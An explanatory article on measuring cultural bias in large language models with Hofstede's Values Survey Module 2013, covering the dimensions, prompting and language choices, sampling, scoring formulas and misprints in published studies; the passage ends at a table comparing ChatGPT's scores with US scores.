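# Measuring cultural bias in large language models with Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and the limits of closed-ended surveys

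## Hofstede's dimensions and why they are applied to language models

Hofstede's cultural dimensions are six scales that compare countries by the values their inhabitants report, such as how readily they accept inequality of power or how far they see themselves as independent of a group. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) developed the first four in the 1970s from surveys of IBM employees. He and Michael Minkov later issued a short questionnaire covering all six, the Values Survey Module of 2013 (VSM 2013).

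Researchers now give that questionnaire to large language models. They convert the answers into six scores and compare these with countries' scores to see which country's values the answers resemble. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models with the United States and China, asking the questions in both English and Chinese.

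### From IBM's staff surveys to six dimensions

Hofstede joined IBM in 1965 as a manager of personnel research and helped to build an opinion survey for its staff around the world. According to Hofstede (2006), in *What did GLOBE really measure?*, the company first held open-ended pilot interviews with personnel in nine countries and developed the questionnaire from those. The questionnaire had about 150 questions, according to the online exhibition on the life and work of Geert Hofstede, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5, on everyday matters such as salary, job security and relations with the boss. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM gathered about 117,000 completed questionnaires from subsidiaries in 72 countries.

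IBM wanted a management tool, but Hofstede found a pattern across countries when he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but ranking the countries by either group's answers gave the same order. Each ranking compared people who did the same job for the same employer, so nationality was the main remaining explanation for the order. Hofstede found the larger country differences again among 362 managers from about 30 countries whom he taught at a business school in Lausanne. Their employers had no connection to IBM. The managers all answered in English, so the differences could not come from the translation of the questions, as Hofstede (2002) pointed out in *Dimensions do not exist*.

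Hofstede found the dimensions by applying factor analysis to country averages. This statistical method groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. It put some questions with no obvious connection in subject into the same group because the same countries scored high on them. Hofstede published the four resulting groups in 1980 in *Culture's Consequences*, with scores for 40 countries.

The fifth dimension came from a survey of 23 countries by the Canadian psychologist Michael Harris Bond and his team, who used a questionnaire first written in Chinese. The dimension contrasts thrift and perseverance with respect for tradition. Hofstede saw the addition as a correction to the Western outlook of researchers like himself. The sixth dates from 2007, when Minkov, a Bulgarian scholar, analysed a general opinion survey with questions about happiness and life satisfaction, which a workplace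 survey was unlikely to cover. Hofstede adopted it in 2010. He also replaced his older scores for the fifth dimension with Minkov's, so the published country scores now come from several surveys taken decades apart.

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 questions about values, four for each dimension, and six more about the respondent's sex, age, schooling, job and nationality. Every value question offers five numbered answers. The table gives one question for each dimension.

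| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Example from the VSM 2013 | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (PDI) | People with little power expect and accept that others have far more | "How often, in your experience, are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss" | Always |
| Individualism (IDV) | Ties between people are loose, and each person looks after himself or herself and the immediate family | Importance of a job that family and friends respect | Very little or none |
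| Masculinity (MAS) | Society prizes achievement, toughness and material success, and expects different emotional roles of men and women | Importance of recognition for good performance | Utmost |
| Uncertainty avoidance (UAI) | Ambiguous or unknown situations make people feel threatened | Whether a manager can be good without a precise answer to everything subordinates ask | Strongly disagree |
| Long-term orientation (LTO) | People see the world as changing and prepare for the future, where a low score means that the past is the moral guide | Importance of thrift | Utmost |
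| Indulgence (IVR) | Society leaves people free to enjoy life and follow their impulses | "Are you a happy person?" | Always |

The names of the dimensions are easy to misread. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* describes uncertainty avoidance as anxiety about the unknown, which is why one of its four questions asks about the respondent's health, and warns that the dimension has nothing to do with avoiding risk or obeying rules. Individualism does not mean egoism. The masculinity questions in the IBM survey never mentioned gender roles, and Hofstede chose the name because this was the only dimension on which men consistently scored higher than women. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes updated country scores, has since renamed it "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" without changing its meaning or scores.

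Hofstede called the six dimensions constructs, meaning that researchers invent them rather than discover them, and that they are justified by what they predict. By 2001 he could list more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and outside data. For instance, countries with high power distance tend to have more unequal incomes, and people tend to drive faster in countries with high uncertainty avoidance.

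### Scores for countries, not for persons

Hofstede, who had trained as a psychologist, first looked for patterns across individuals. In a 2011 essay for BBVA OpenMind, he recalled a long struggle with the data, which made much more sense once he compared countries' average answers. Two questions belong to the same dimension because their country averages tend to be correlated, positively or negatively. Individuals' answers to the same two questions are usually uncorrelated, and sometimes they correlate in the opposite direction.

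In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the standard demonstration of how this can happen, using American census data. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) reports that foreign-born individuals in Robinson's data were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), but states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (−0.53). It would have been wrong to conclude from the state figures that immigrants were more literate. Social scientists call this mistake, inferring the traits of members from the traits of their group, the ecological fallacy.

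McSweeney, one of Hofstede's harshest critics, can cite Hofstede himself against researchers who apply the dimensions to individuals. By Hofstede's own calculation, nationality accounts for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in individual answers. Minkov and Hofstede call the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", and Hofstede complained that, of 180 studies in one review of research using his framework, 100 had applied it to individuals. McSweeney also accuses Hofstede of doing the same when it suited him. In practice, applying the dimensions this way can be silly as well as unfair. McSweeney repeats a report that the chairman of DaimlerChrysler refused to put a Japanese manager in charge of a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" would not mix, although most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

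A single respondent's completed questionnaire therefore yields no meaningful dimension score. The formulas can turn one person's 24 answers into six numbers, but Hofstede grouped the questions by how their country averages vary together, and one person's answers don't necessarily follow the same pattern.

There is no guarantee that Hofstede's dimensions apply to a language model, which is neither a country nor a person who grew up in one. Researchers therefore ask a model the same questions many times and average the answers. *The American Ghost in the Machine* treats each combination of model and prompt as a population of 50 respondents, the number the VSM manual recommends for a human group, and *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* uses 20, the manual's minimum. This meets the manual's sample-size requirement but does not make the model a society, because its runs differ through chance in the choice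 of words rather than in age, temperament and circumstances, as employees do.

A model's score supports only a comparison: on these four questions, its average answers are closer to one country's than to another's. The same is true of countries' scores. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a country that scores 43 on individualism, which counts as individualist compared with a country that scores 28 but not compared with one that scores 64. Calling a model "collectivist" is therefore incomplete without saying which country it is being compared with.

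The difference between countries and individuals also matters in cultural prompting, where researchers tell a model to answer as a person from a particular country, such as Japan. They can check whether the model's average answer is close to Japan's published score, but a model could pass this test by giving the Japanese average every time, which would misrepresent nearly every individual. If nationality explains about 4 per cent of the variance, accurate imitations of 50 Japanese respondents would vary almost as much as the answers of 50 people drawn from all the countries in the survey.

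### How a model's answers come to lean

Hofstede held that people acquire their basic values in the first ten years of life, from parents and surroundings, and mostly without noticing. A language model has no such upbringing, but it could acquire a cultural lean in either of two stages of training. In the first, its developer trains it to predict the next word across a large collection of text, so opinions that are common in the text become likely continuations. If most of the management writing in the collection says that a good boss consults the staff, the model is likely to answer "very important" when the questionnaire asks how important it is to have a boss who consults you, whatever employees in Malaysia or Guatemala would reply. A collection with far more English text than Thai or Sinhala would make the model's answers lean towards opinions common in places where people write in English.

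The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more probable. The raters' tastes and the company's written guidelines for them therefore influence the model's answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) connects this stage with a loss of steerability, meaning that a user's prompt is less able to move the model between perspectives.

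Hofstede distinguished what people personally desire from what they think they ought to desire, and he said that the IBM questions mostly measured the first. Training on human preferences rewards answers that raters approve of, so it could well also pull a model towards what people think they ought to desire, even on questions written to measure personal desires.

The measurement assumes only that a model's answers lean in some direction with reasonable consistency, not that the model holds values as a person does. *Cultural alignment* is the degree to which a model's answers agree with those of people in a given country. (Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what its developers or users intend.) *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* expresses cultural alignment as a distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the country's scores on each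 dimension. A smaller distance means closer alignment.

*Cultural bias* is a systematic lean of a model's answers towards the values of some countries over others. Showing it requires comparing the model with more than one country, because a model whose answers were equally far from every country's would align poorly with all of them but favour none. The scales have no neutral point from which to measure bias, and any set of answers will be closer to some countries' than to others'. People who complain of cultural bias usually object to a model's default answers, those it gives when nobody has named a country, because users in Lagos and Los Angeles receive the same ones.

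*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) disputes the definition of alignment as agreement with survey respondents. It traces the definition to AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), who compared models' answers to 30 survey questions with those of human participants, and finds the same approach in later work with Hofstede's six dimensions. It concludes that such comparisons are a flawed test of cultural alignment, whatever scores they produce, because they assume that survey results characterise a culture. Hofstede himself only partly shared that assumption. When critics called surveys unsuitable for measuring cultural differences, he replied that surveys should not be the only method.

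### Why this questionnaire

The VSM 2013 is attractive largely for practical reasons. Its 24 value questions fit on three pages, and a program can read the numbered answers without human help. The survey is free for research, and its manual supplies the scoring formulas. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers 23 translations, though volunteers supplied them and nobody on the Hofstede side has checked their quality. The human country scores are also free. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* provides them as spreadsheets that researchers may use without asking permission. They cover between 76 and 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

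A researcher with access to a model can therefore get from the first question to a comparison with dozens of countries in an afternoon, without surveying any people. That convenience would have worried Hofstede, who in a 2013 article described comparing national cultures as complex anthropological research and "not something for amateurs", and added that his hesitation about uncontrolled use of the instrument had never gone away. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, raised doubts about the questionnaire's validity among human respondents after testing three of its six scales in 57 countries.

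Some researchers use Hofstede's dimensions without his questionnaire. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) takes claims from an online debating site and rates how far agreement with each one points towards either end of a dimension. For example, support for investment in renewable energy counts towards long-term orientation. Other researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), which grew out of a European survey in the 1980s and polls samples of adults in about 100 societies, in waves roughly every five years. Minkov's sixth dimension and the 30 questions that AlKhamissi and colleagues put to models both come from the WVS.

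GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) surveyed about 17,000 managers in 951 organisations across 62 societies between 1994 and 1997. It expanded the five dimensions Hofstede had at the time to nine and asked managers both how their society is and how it should be on each one, which gives every society 18 scores.

With the VSM 2013, a full measurement of a language model goes through these steps:

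1. The researcher puts the 24 value questions to the model many times, having settled the wording, the language and whether the prompt names a country.
2. The manual's formulas turn the mean answers into one score for each dimension.
3. The researcher chooses the human scores to set beside them, usually the published country scores.
4. The comparison shows which countries the model's answers lie close to. How far the result generalises depends on which models the researcher tested, and most studies have tested Western ones.
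5. Repeat runs with reordered options or reworded questions show whether the scores are stable or an accident of the format.
6. The researcher asks again without fixed answers, and a person or a second model scores the free text.

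## Putting the questionnaire to a language model

People answer the VSM 2013 on a printed form, circling one number for each question. To give it to a language model, a tester has to turn the form into prompts and decide who is supposed to be answering, which language to use, what format the answer should take and how many times to ask. Any of these decisions can change the scores.

The form's first question appears in all of them. It asks how important it would be "to you", in an ideal job, to "have sufficient time for your personal or home life", on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The individualism score rises by 35 points if the average answer moves one step towards "utmost", so small changes in the prompt can change the score a good deal.

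### Who is answering

A tester can send the question unchanged, without specifying whom the model should answer as. The reply is a default answer, the closest the questionnaire comes to measuring the model's own leaning. But a language model has no job or home, so it is unclear whom "you" refers to. The model may refuse to answer, or it may answer as some unidentified person.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* gives the model a role even in the condition that names no country. The instruction there is "You are an average person answering a survey question", which *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* also uses. The model has to supply that person's nationality. If it supplies an American one, that is a bias worth knowing about, but the bias is in the model's picture of a typical person and not necessarily in the preferences it expresses without a role.

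Both studies also reworded part of the questionnaire to get answers at all. They removed "to you" from the home-life question, which still refers to "your personal or home life". The question about keeping time free for fun now asks about "the average person's private life". All four individualism questions still ask about the respondent's ideal job, while all four indulgence questions ask about the average person, so one model's six scores mix stated preferences with guesses about other people. Another reworded question asks how proud the average person is to be a citizen of "their country", but if the prompt names no country, it is unclear which one is meant.

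Adding "Imagine you are a young female from Saudi Arabia" turns the home-life question into role-play. For *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) wrote 12 Saudi personas and 12 matching American ones, each giving the country alone or with a gender, an age group or both. They put the VSM 2013 to JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 and which returns a probability for every answer option but never writes text. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used more detailed personas for questions from the World Values Survey. Their template varies age, sex, marital status, education and social class, which gives 108 different personas. A tester with a human sample could write a persona to match each respondent, using their answers to the VSM's background questions.

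The prompt can also ask about people in a country instead of asking the model to be one of them.

| Who answers | What the prompt adds to the home-life question | What the answer reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The model as itself | Nothing | The model's default lean |
| An average person, no country | "You are an average person answering a survey question." | The model's idea of a typical person |
| A persona | "Imagine you are a young female from Saudi Arabia." | Role-play |
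| The average person in a country | "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." | Role-play mixed with knowledge of, or stereotypes about, Japan |
| Somebody else | A description of the respondent, then "Which answer would they choose?" | Knowledge or stereotypes |

A model might reproduce Saudi answers accurately on request and still give American ones whenever nobody mentions Saudi Arabia. Accurate answers under cultural prompting therefore do not refute a claim that the default answers are biased. The right target also depends on whom the model is asked to represent. A country's average suits "the average person", but a young woman's answers may properly lie some way from it.

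For JEV, Asseri and Asseri drew a line from the average profile of the American personas (0) to that of the Saudi personas (1). Without a persona, JEV's answers fell near the American end, at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. But the English answers also lay about 61 points to the side of the line, which was 100 points long, so they were closer to the American profile than to the Saudi one without matching it. Asseri and Asseri repeated the test with eight versions of the request in each language. The answers without a persona stayed closer to the American personas in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was the Arabic version that asked which answer an undescribed respondent would choose, where they fell about midway, at 0.53.

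The personas look partly like stereotypes. The Saudi personas scored 43 points below the American ones on indulgence, compared with a gap of 16 points in the published country scores. They also scored 33 points lower on long-term orientation, mainly because they expressed more national pride and attached more importance to doing a friend a service, whereas the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one. The published scores have mixed origins, so they are only a rough guide to how large the gap should be, but this less easily explains why the order is reversed. Age shifted JEV's answers about as much as nationality did, so a prompt that gives only a country leaves the model to fill in an age that may matter just as much.

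### Which language

Researchers can prompt the model in a country's own language because its people answered the survey in that language and will mostly use the model in it. They can also prompt in English for every country, which holds the model's command of the language constant. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, used English prompts for personas from all 14 of their countries for this reason.

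The language of a prompt is a weak substitute for culture, though some testers ask questions in Arabic and treat the answers as Arab values. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries. Spain and Mexico have different published scores, but a Spanish prompt doesn't indicate which country is meant. Many Indians and Nigerians would ask a model questions in English. Switching languages also changes which training text most affects the answer, how competent the model is, and the question itself.

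Even the home-life question changes a little in translation. The Chinese version in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* restores the "to you" that the English one lacks, and its word for "home" also means "family". The question is meant to detect individualism, so a reader who thinks of time with relatives may be answering a rather different question from one who thinks of time alone. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models play the same people in Lithuanian and in English while answering three workplace questionnaires, and the answers differed by an average of 0.26 of a point per question. A shift of that size on the home-life question alone would move the individualism score by 9 points.

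Naming the country seems to shift a model's answers more than using its language. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, switching from English to Chinese without naming a country reduced the six models' total distance from China's scores by 15 per cent. Staying in English and naming China reduced it by 30 per cent, and doing both was less effective than naming China in English. With JEV, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers by 87 per cent of the published difference between the two countries in English, but only 62 per cent in Arabic. Asseri and Asseri then mixed the languages, putting an English persona description before an Arabic question and the reverse, and traced the shortfall mainly to the language of the questions. JEV's developer trained it mostly on English and warns that it is less accurate in other languages, so the shortfall may come from poorer comprehension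 or from the translation, neither of which has much to do with Saudi values.

If resources allow, a tester should run the questionnaire in both languages, with and without the country's name. This at least separates the effect of language from the effect of the persona.

### Blanks, numbers and probabilities

The first models researchers tested this way could not answer questions. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, three multilingual models trained largely to guess hidden words in a text. They rewrote the home-life question as a sentence with a gap, "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is …", and compared the probabilities each model gave to "important" and "unimportant" in the gap. The question's score was the difference between the two log probabilities.

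Arora and colleagues did the same for all 24 VSM questions and 238 from the World Values Survey, in 13 languages. They chose languages spoken mainly in one country or a small region, so Romanian stood for Romania, Urdu for Pakistan and Korean for South Korea. To keep the grammar intact, they machine-translated each sentence with the answer word already in it, then located the translated word (German *wichtig*, for instance) and blanked it out. They used the VSM formulas to convert the results into six scores per language. Because differences between logarithms are not confined to a scale from 1 to 5, some scores fell far outside the usual range. XLM-R's indulgence score for Vietnam, for example, was −167. They therefore compared only the countries' rankings with Hofstede's.

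No model's ranking of the countries significantly matched Hofstede's on any dimension. The rank correlations ranged from −0.44 for mBERT to 0.38 for XLM-R, both on indulgence. With only 13 countries, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. The disagreement among the models is stronger evidence against the method. mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia, yet their rankings of the countries on masculinity correlated at −0.41. If the method were measuring the values of Romanians or Koreans through their languages, models trained on such similar text should have agreed more.

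Arora and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's editors do not represent their countries, and that people express themselves differently online and in surveys. The probe may also be unreliable. "Unimportant" is a much rarer word than "important", and the size of that difference may vary between languages for reasons unrelated to values. The probe also offers only these two words, which excludes the answer "of moderate importance".

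Researchers can give a chat model the whole question. *The American Ghost in the Machine* lists the five answers after the home-life question and tells the model to reply only with a number, without giving reasons. This forced-choice format works with any publicly available model, and a program can read the replies. But a reply of "2" doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or close to answering "1".

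Option probabilities keep that information. Suppose a model gives the home-life question a probability of 0.3 for answer 1, 0.5 for answer 2 and 0.2 for answer 3. The expected answer is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9, whereas a tester who records only the most likely option gets 2 every time. That difference of 0.1 changes the individualism score by 3.5 points. Asseri and Asseri used expected answers to score JEV. Many companies do not let outsiders read their models' internal probabilities. A tester can instead ask the model to write out a probability for each option, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) did alongside a single-answer prompt. But these written probabilities are also generated text, and may not match how often the model would actually choose each option.

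### When the model refuses

A model asked about its home life may reply that it is an AI and has none, or discuss work–life balance at length without giving a number. Rewording the question is the most common remedy in the two studies above, but it changes what the question measures.

Testers can also drop the model. *The American Ghost in the Machine* originally included Google's Gemini but removed it after several versions had trouble following instructions and often gave unrelated replies. This leaves a sample of models that comply with surveys, which may not be typical in other respects.

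Dropping single refusals, or asking again until a number appears, means averaging over the valid answers only. This can bias the score unless the model refuses at random. For example, if the model refuses the home-life question in 20 of 50 runs when answering as itself, but never when it plays an American, its default score rests on the 30 runs in which it answered as though it had a home. In those runs it had probably already adopted a human role. Counting each refusal as a 3 would be worse, because it records a moderate opinion that the model never expressed.

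Using a base model, which has had no post-training and so has not learned to refuse, does not solve the problem. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found a much higher share of invalid answers among base models than among instruction-tuned ones. JEV cannot refuse, because it returns probabilities for any question. This makes testing somewhat easier but removes a useful warning that a question makes no sense to ask.

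### Fifty answers are not fifty respondents

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* criticised earlier studies for collecting fewer than 20 answers to each question. *The American Ghost in the Machine* collected 50. Both papers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to its maximum in an attempt to imitate the variety of a human population.

This variety often did not appear. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 41.95 on individualism when it was given no country, and the same when answering as an American, a Japanese or a French person. It scored 6.95 when answering as an Iranian, an Indian or a Chinese person. The gap is exactly 35 points, or one whole step on one question. Scores would differ by whole steps like this if nearly all 50 runs gave the same number for each question.

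The study sent each question separately, so the 50 answers to each question do not form 50 completed questionnaires. The seventeenth answer about home life, for example, is not linked to the seventeenth answer about job security. Hofstede's formulas can still be applied because they use only averages, but the data cannot be used to study which answers go together in one respondent.

More repetitions make an average more precise. If the answers to the home-life question have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 0.04 with 50 runs (0.3/√50) and 0.004 with 5,000. But the average describes only how this model responds to this exact prompt, because all the runs share one set of weights and one wording. Statistical tests that treat the runs as independent people will find "significant" differences between almost any two prompts.

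Asseri and Asseri avoided this mistake. They sent every prompt 30 times in each formulation and found that the expected answer varied by only 0.03 of a point on average. JEV reports its probabilities directly, so repeated calls return much the same figures and should vary less than calls to a model that picks one option at random. They averaged the 30 calls and used the 12 matched personas as their units of analysis, noting that even these were not a sample of people.

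Answers from models that generate text also vary less than people's answers do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several questions on which people disagree. Survey researchers expect a person's answers to vary, because each one depends on which considerations come to mind at the time. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, the instruction-tuned models, sampled 200 times per case, varied less than the human respondents.

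Giving the model many personas makes its answers more varied, but still less varied than people's. Zhang, Xu and Zhang gave six small open-weight models the backgrounds of real World Values Survey respondents, 80 from each of 14 countries, and asked them 31 questions. They measured diversity as the average disagreement between personas from different countries, on a scale where 0 means identical answers. On a five-option question such as the home-life one, answers of 1 and 2 would score 25, and answers of 1 and 5 would score 100. The human respondents scored 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2.

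They then trained the models further on survey answers from the same countries, a common way of making a model "culturally aware". Agreement with the matching human respondents rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell below 11 in all of them, and to 0.5 in one version of Google's Gemma 2. People used 3.6 different options per question on average, while the retrained models used 1.1 to 1.7. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54 per cent of the human respondents chose "somewhat". Nearly all the retrained models answered "not very much" for every persona, a safe choice because it is never far from anyone's answer.

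The training set had only 20 respondents per country, and larger models may keep more variety. Still, the result shows that a model can improve its alignment score while losing the ability to tell people apart.

A model can therefore be too consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) proposes comparing how consistently a model answers repeated questions with how consistently people answer when asked again later, and it counts consistency above the human level as an error too. A tester who only wants a model's default leaning can accept near-identical answers, and should report them as one respondent's, but someone using the model to stand in for 50 Saudis can't accept them.

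### What a report of the test must state

For others to repeat a test, its report has to give:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, and the temperature and any other settings
- the full text of every prompt in every language, including the instruction used when no country is named
- every departure from the official wording, question by question, and the origin of each translation
- whether each question went out alone or together with the others
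- whether the answer was a forced option, a probability read from the model or a probability the model wrote down
- the number of refusals and unusable answers for each question and persona, and what the tester did with them
- the number of repetitions, the spread of the answers, and what the statistical tests count as one respondent
- the mean answer to each of the 24 questions, so that others can recalculate the scores

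## Turning the answers into dimension scores

The VSM 2013 manual gives one formula for each dimension. In the formulas, m01 is a group's average answer to question 1, m02 is its average answer to question 2, and so on. C is a number that the researcher chooses, and it can differ between dimensions.

| Dimension | Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDI | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C | 40 | 80 |
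| IDV | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C | 91 | 20 |
| MAS | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C | 62 | 66 |
| UAI | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C | 46 | 30 |
| LTO | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C | 26 | 87 |
| IVR | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C | 68 | 24 |

The last two columns give the published country scores listed in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024). These scores predate October 2023, when The Culture Factor revised individualism and long-term orientation and markedly lowered the American individualism score. The calculations below use the older scores because the studies in question did.

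To see how a formula works, suppose a model answers the individualism questions 50 times as an American and 50 times as a Chinese person, with these invented averages:

| Question | American persona | Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for personal or home life | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4. Security of employment | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6. Interesting work | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 9. A job respected by family and friends | 2.8 | 2.0 |

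A lower number means people value an item more, so the first term of the formula, m04 − m01, is positive when people care more about their own time than about job security. The second term is positive when they care more about interesting work than about having a job their family respects.

The American persona scores 35(1.9 − 1.6) + 35(2.8 − 1.8) = 10.5 + 35 = 45.5, plus C. The Chinese persona scores 35(1.4 − 2.0) + 35(2.0 − 2.1) = −21 − 3.5 = −24.5, plus the same C, so the difference is 70 points.

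Some people call everything important, regardless of how individualist they are. This habit lowers all four averages together, so subtracting one answer from another cancels its effect on the individualism score. But a language model that answers "2" to every question scores exactly C on all six dimensions, so its apparent culture depends only on the value the researcher chose for C.

### Misprints in the formulas

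*Medical Students' and Trainees' Country-By-Gender Profiles* (Monrouxe, Chandratilake and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the weights above from the manual, and Asseri and Asseri give the same ones. Several papers on language models print different weights. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 25 instead of 35 in the second masculinity term, and *CulFiT* (2025) repeats the figure. If the average answers about living in a desirable area and about chances for promotion are one step apart, the wrong weight changes the masculinity score by 10 points, which is more than the 4-point difference between the United States and China.

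*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) prints 35 as the coefficient of both terms in the power distance formula, but the second should be 25. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* puts the constant C in the uncertainty avoidance formula inside a bracket, where it is multiplied by 25. This second error is harmless as long as every group gets the same C.

Reversed answer codes can cause larger errors. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reverses the answers to question 20, on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, before it applies the formulas. Geert Hofstede BV's form already codes "never" as 1 and "always" as 5, as the power distance formula requires. Unless the study's version of the question lists the options in the opposite order, the reversal makes more frequent fear lower the power distance score instead of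 raising it.

If an appendix misprints a weight, the calculation may still be correct, since the code may contain the right one. Readers can check the scores only if the paper also gives the 24 average answers.

### How far one answer moves a score

A one-step change on one question moves a score by 25, 35 or 40 points, depending on the question's weight. The 71-point gap between the United States and China on individualism therefore amounts to about two steps in total across four questions. In the invented example, the personas' average answers differ by at most 0.8 of a step on any question, yet their scores are almost as far apart as the two countries' scores.

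Small changes in the answers can therefore change a dimension score considerably. In the previous section, answers to the Lithuanian and English questionnaires differed by an average of 0.26 of a point per question. If all four individualism answers shifted by that much in the direction that raises the score, the score would rise by 36 points, half the distance between China and the United States. Shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel, but a tester can't count on that.

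The gaps on other dimensions are smaller still. On uncertainty avoidance, the two countries differ by 16 points, or 0.4 of a step on the question about feeling nervous. On masculinity, the gap is about a ninth of a step on one question. A model that gives the same whole-number answer to a question in every run cannot reproduce such gaps, because changing a single answer moves its score by at least 25 points. Combined changes on several questions can come closer, but only by chance.

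Each formula also combines the answers to four questions on the assumption that they measure the same thing. Gerlach and Eriksson tested this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions move together. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. Across 57 countries, it was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The negative value means that answers to the power distance questions tended to move in opposite directions. Two groups can therefore get the same score from quite different answers.

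### What the constant does

C is the same for every group on a given dimension, so changing it shifts all their scores equally and does not affect the differences between them. Its usual purpose is to put scores between 0 and 100, the range people prefer. Without it, individualism scores could in theory run from −280 to 280.

Even some published scores fall outside that range. On Geert Hofstede's data page, Slovakia has a masculinity score of 110 and Greece has an uncertainty avoidance score of 112. The page also has a file with such values trimmed to 100 for researchers who "cannot live with" them.

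Researchers choose C in several ways. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* sets it to zero. Monrouxe and colleagues, who surveyed medical students and trainees in 16 countries, chose constants that made the scores of their largest group, Pakistan, match its published ones. The constants ranged from −35 for indulgence to 98 for uncertainty avoidance. In the invented example, setting C to 45.5 would give the American persona the published score of 91, and the Chinese persona would then score 21, compared with a published 20. Only the Chinese score would be evidence of how well the personas match the published scores, because C was chosen to make the American one match.

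*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* used a third method. It pooled its 36 combinations of model, language and prompt, and chose constants that placed the range of their scores between 0 and 100, or centred it on 50 where the range was wider or narrower than that. Each model's score therefore depends on which other models were in the study, and adding one with extreme answers would have shifted the scores of all the others.

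Stretching scores to fit a range is riskier than shifting them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) normalises its models' scores to a scale from 0 to 100 before comparing them with countries' scores. If normalising means spreading the scores out until they fill the scale, tiny differences between a model's scores for different countries will look as large as the differences between the countries' own scores.

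Hofstede wrote in 2013 that studies giving the questionnaire to new groups of people cannot be expected to reproduce his country scores, though they usually reproduce the differences between those scores. The same caution applies to language models, which differ from his original respondents even more than new groups of people do.

The differences between scores are informative by themselves because they don't depend on a constant. In the data from *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 93 points lower on individualism when it answered in English as a Chinese person than when it answered as an American. The published gap is 71 points, so the direction was right but the difference was too large. Its indulgence score fell by 117 points, compared with a published gap of 44. Its uncertainty avoidance score rose by 51 points, although China's published score is 16 points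 below the American one. Its long-term orientation score hardly moved, although China's published score is 61 points higher.

Scores on different dimensions cannot be compared with each other, because each dimension has its own constant C. The published American scores are 91 for individualism and 40 for power distance, but this does not mean that Americans are more individualist than they are tolerant of hierarchy. Adding 100 to C for power distance would raise the American score to 140 without changing Americans' position relative to the Chinese.

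### Correlating six dimensions within one country

A common test of cultural alignment does not account for this. The researcher computes the rank correlation between a model's six scores and one country's six published scores. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set every C to zero and used this test to conclude that ChatGPT agreed most closely with American culture.

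| Dimension | Published US score | Rank | ChatGPT as an average American | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDV | 91 | 1 | 35 | 2.5 |
| IVR | 68 | 2 | 75 | 1 |
| MAS | 62 | 3 | −40 | 5 |
| UAI | 46 | 4 | 35 | 2.5 |
| PDI | 40 | 5 | 17.5 | 4 |
| LTO | 26 | 6 | −60 | 6 |

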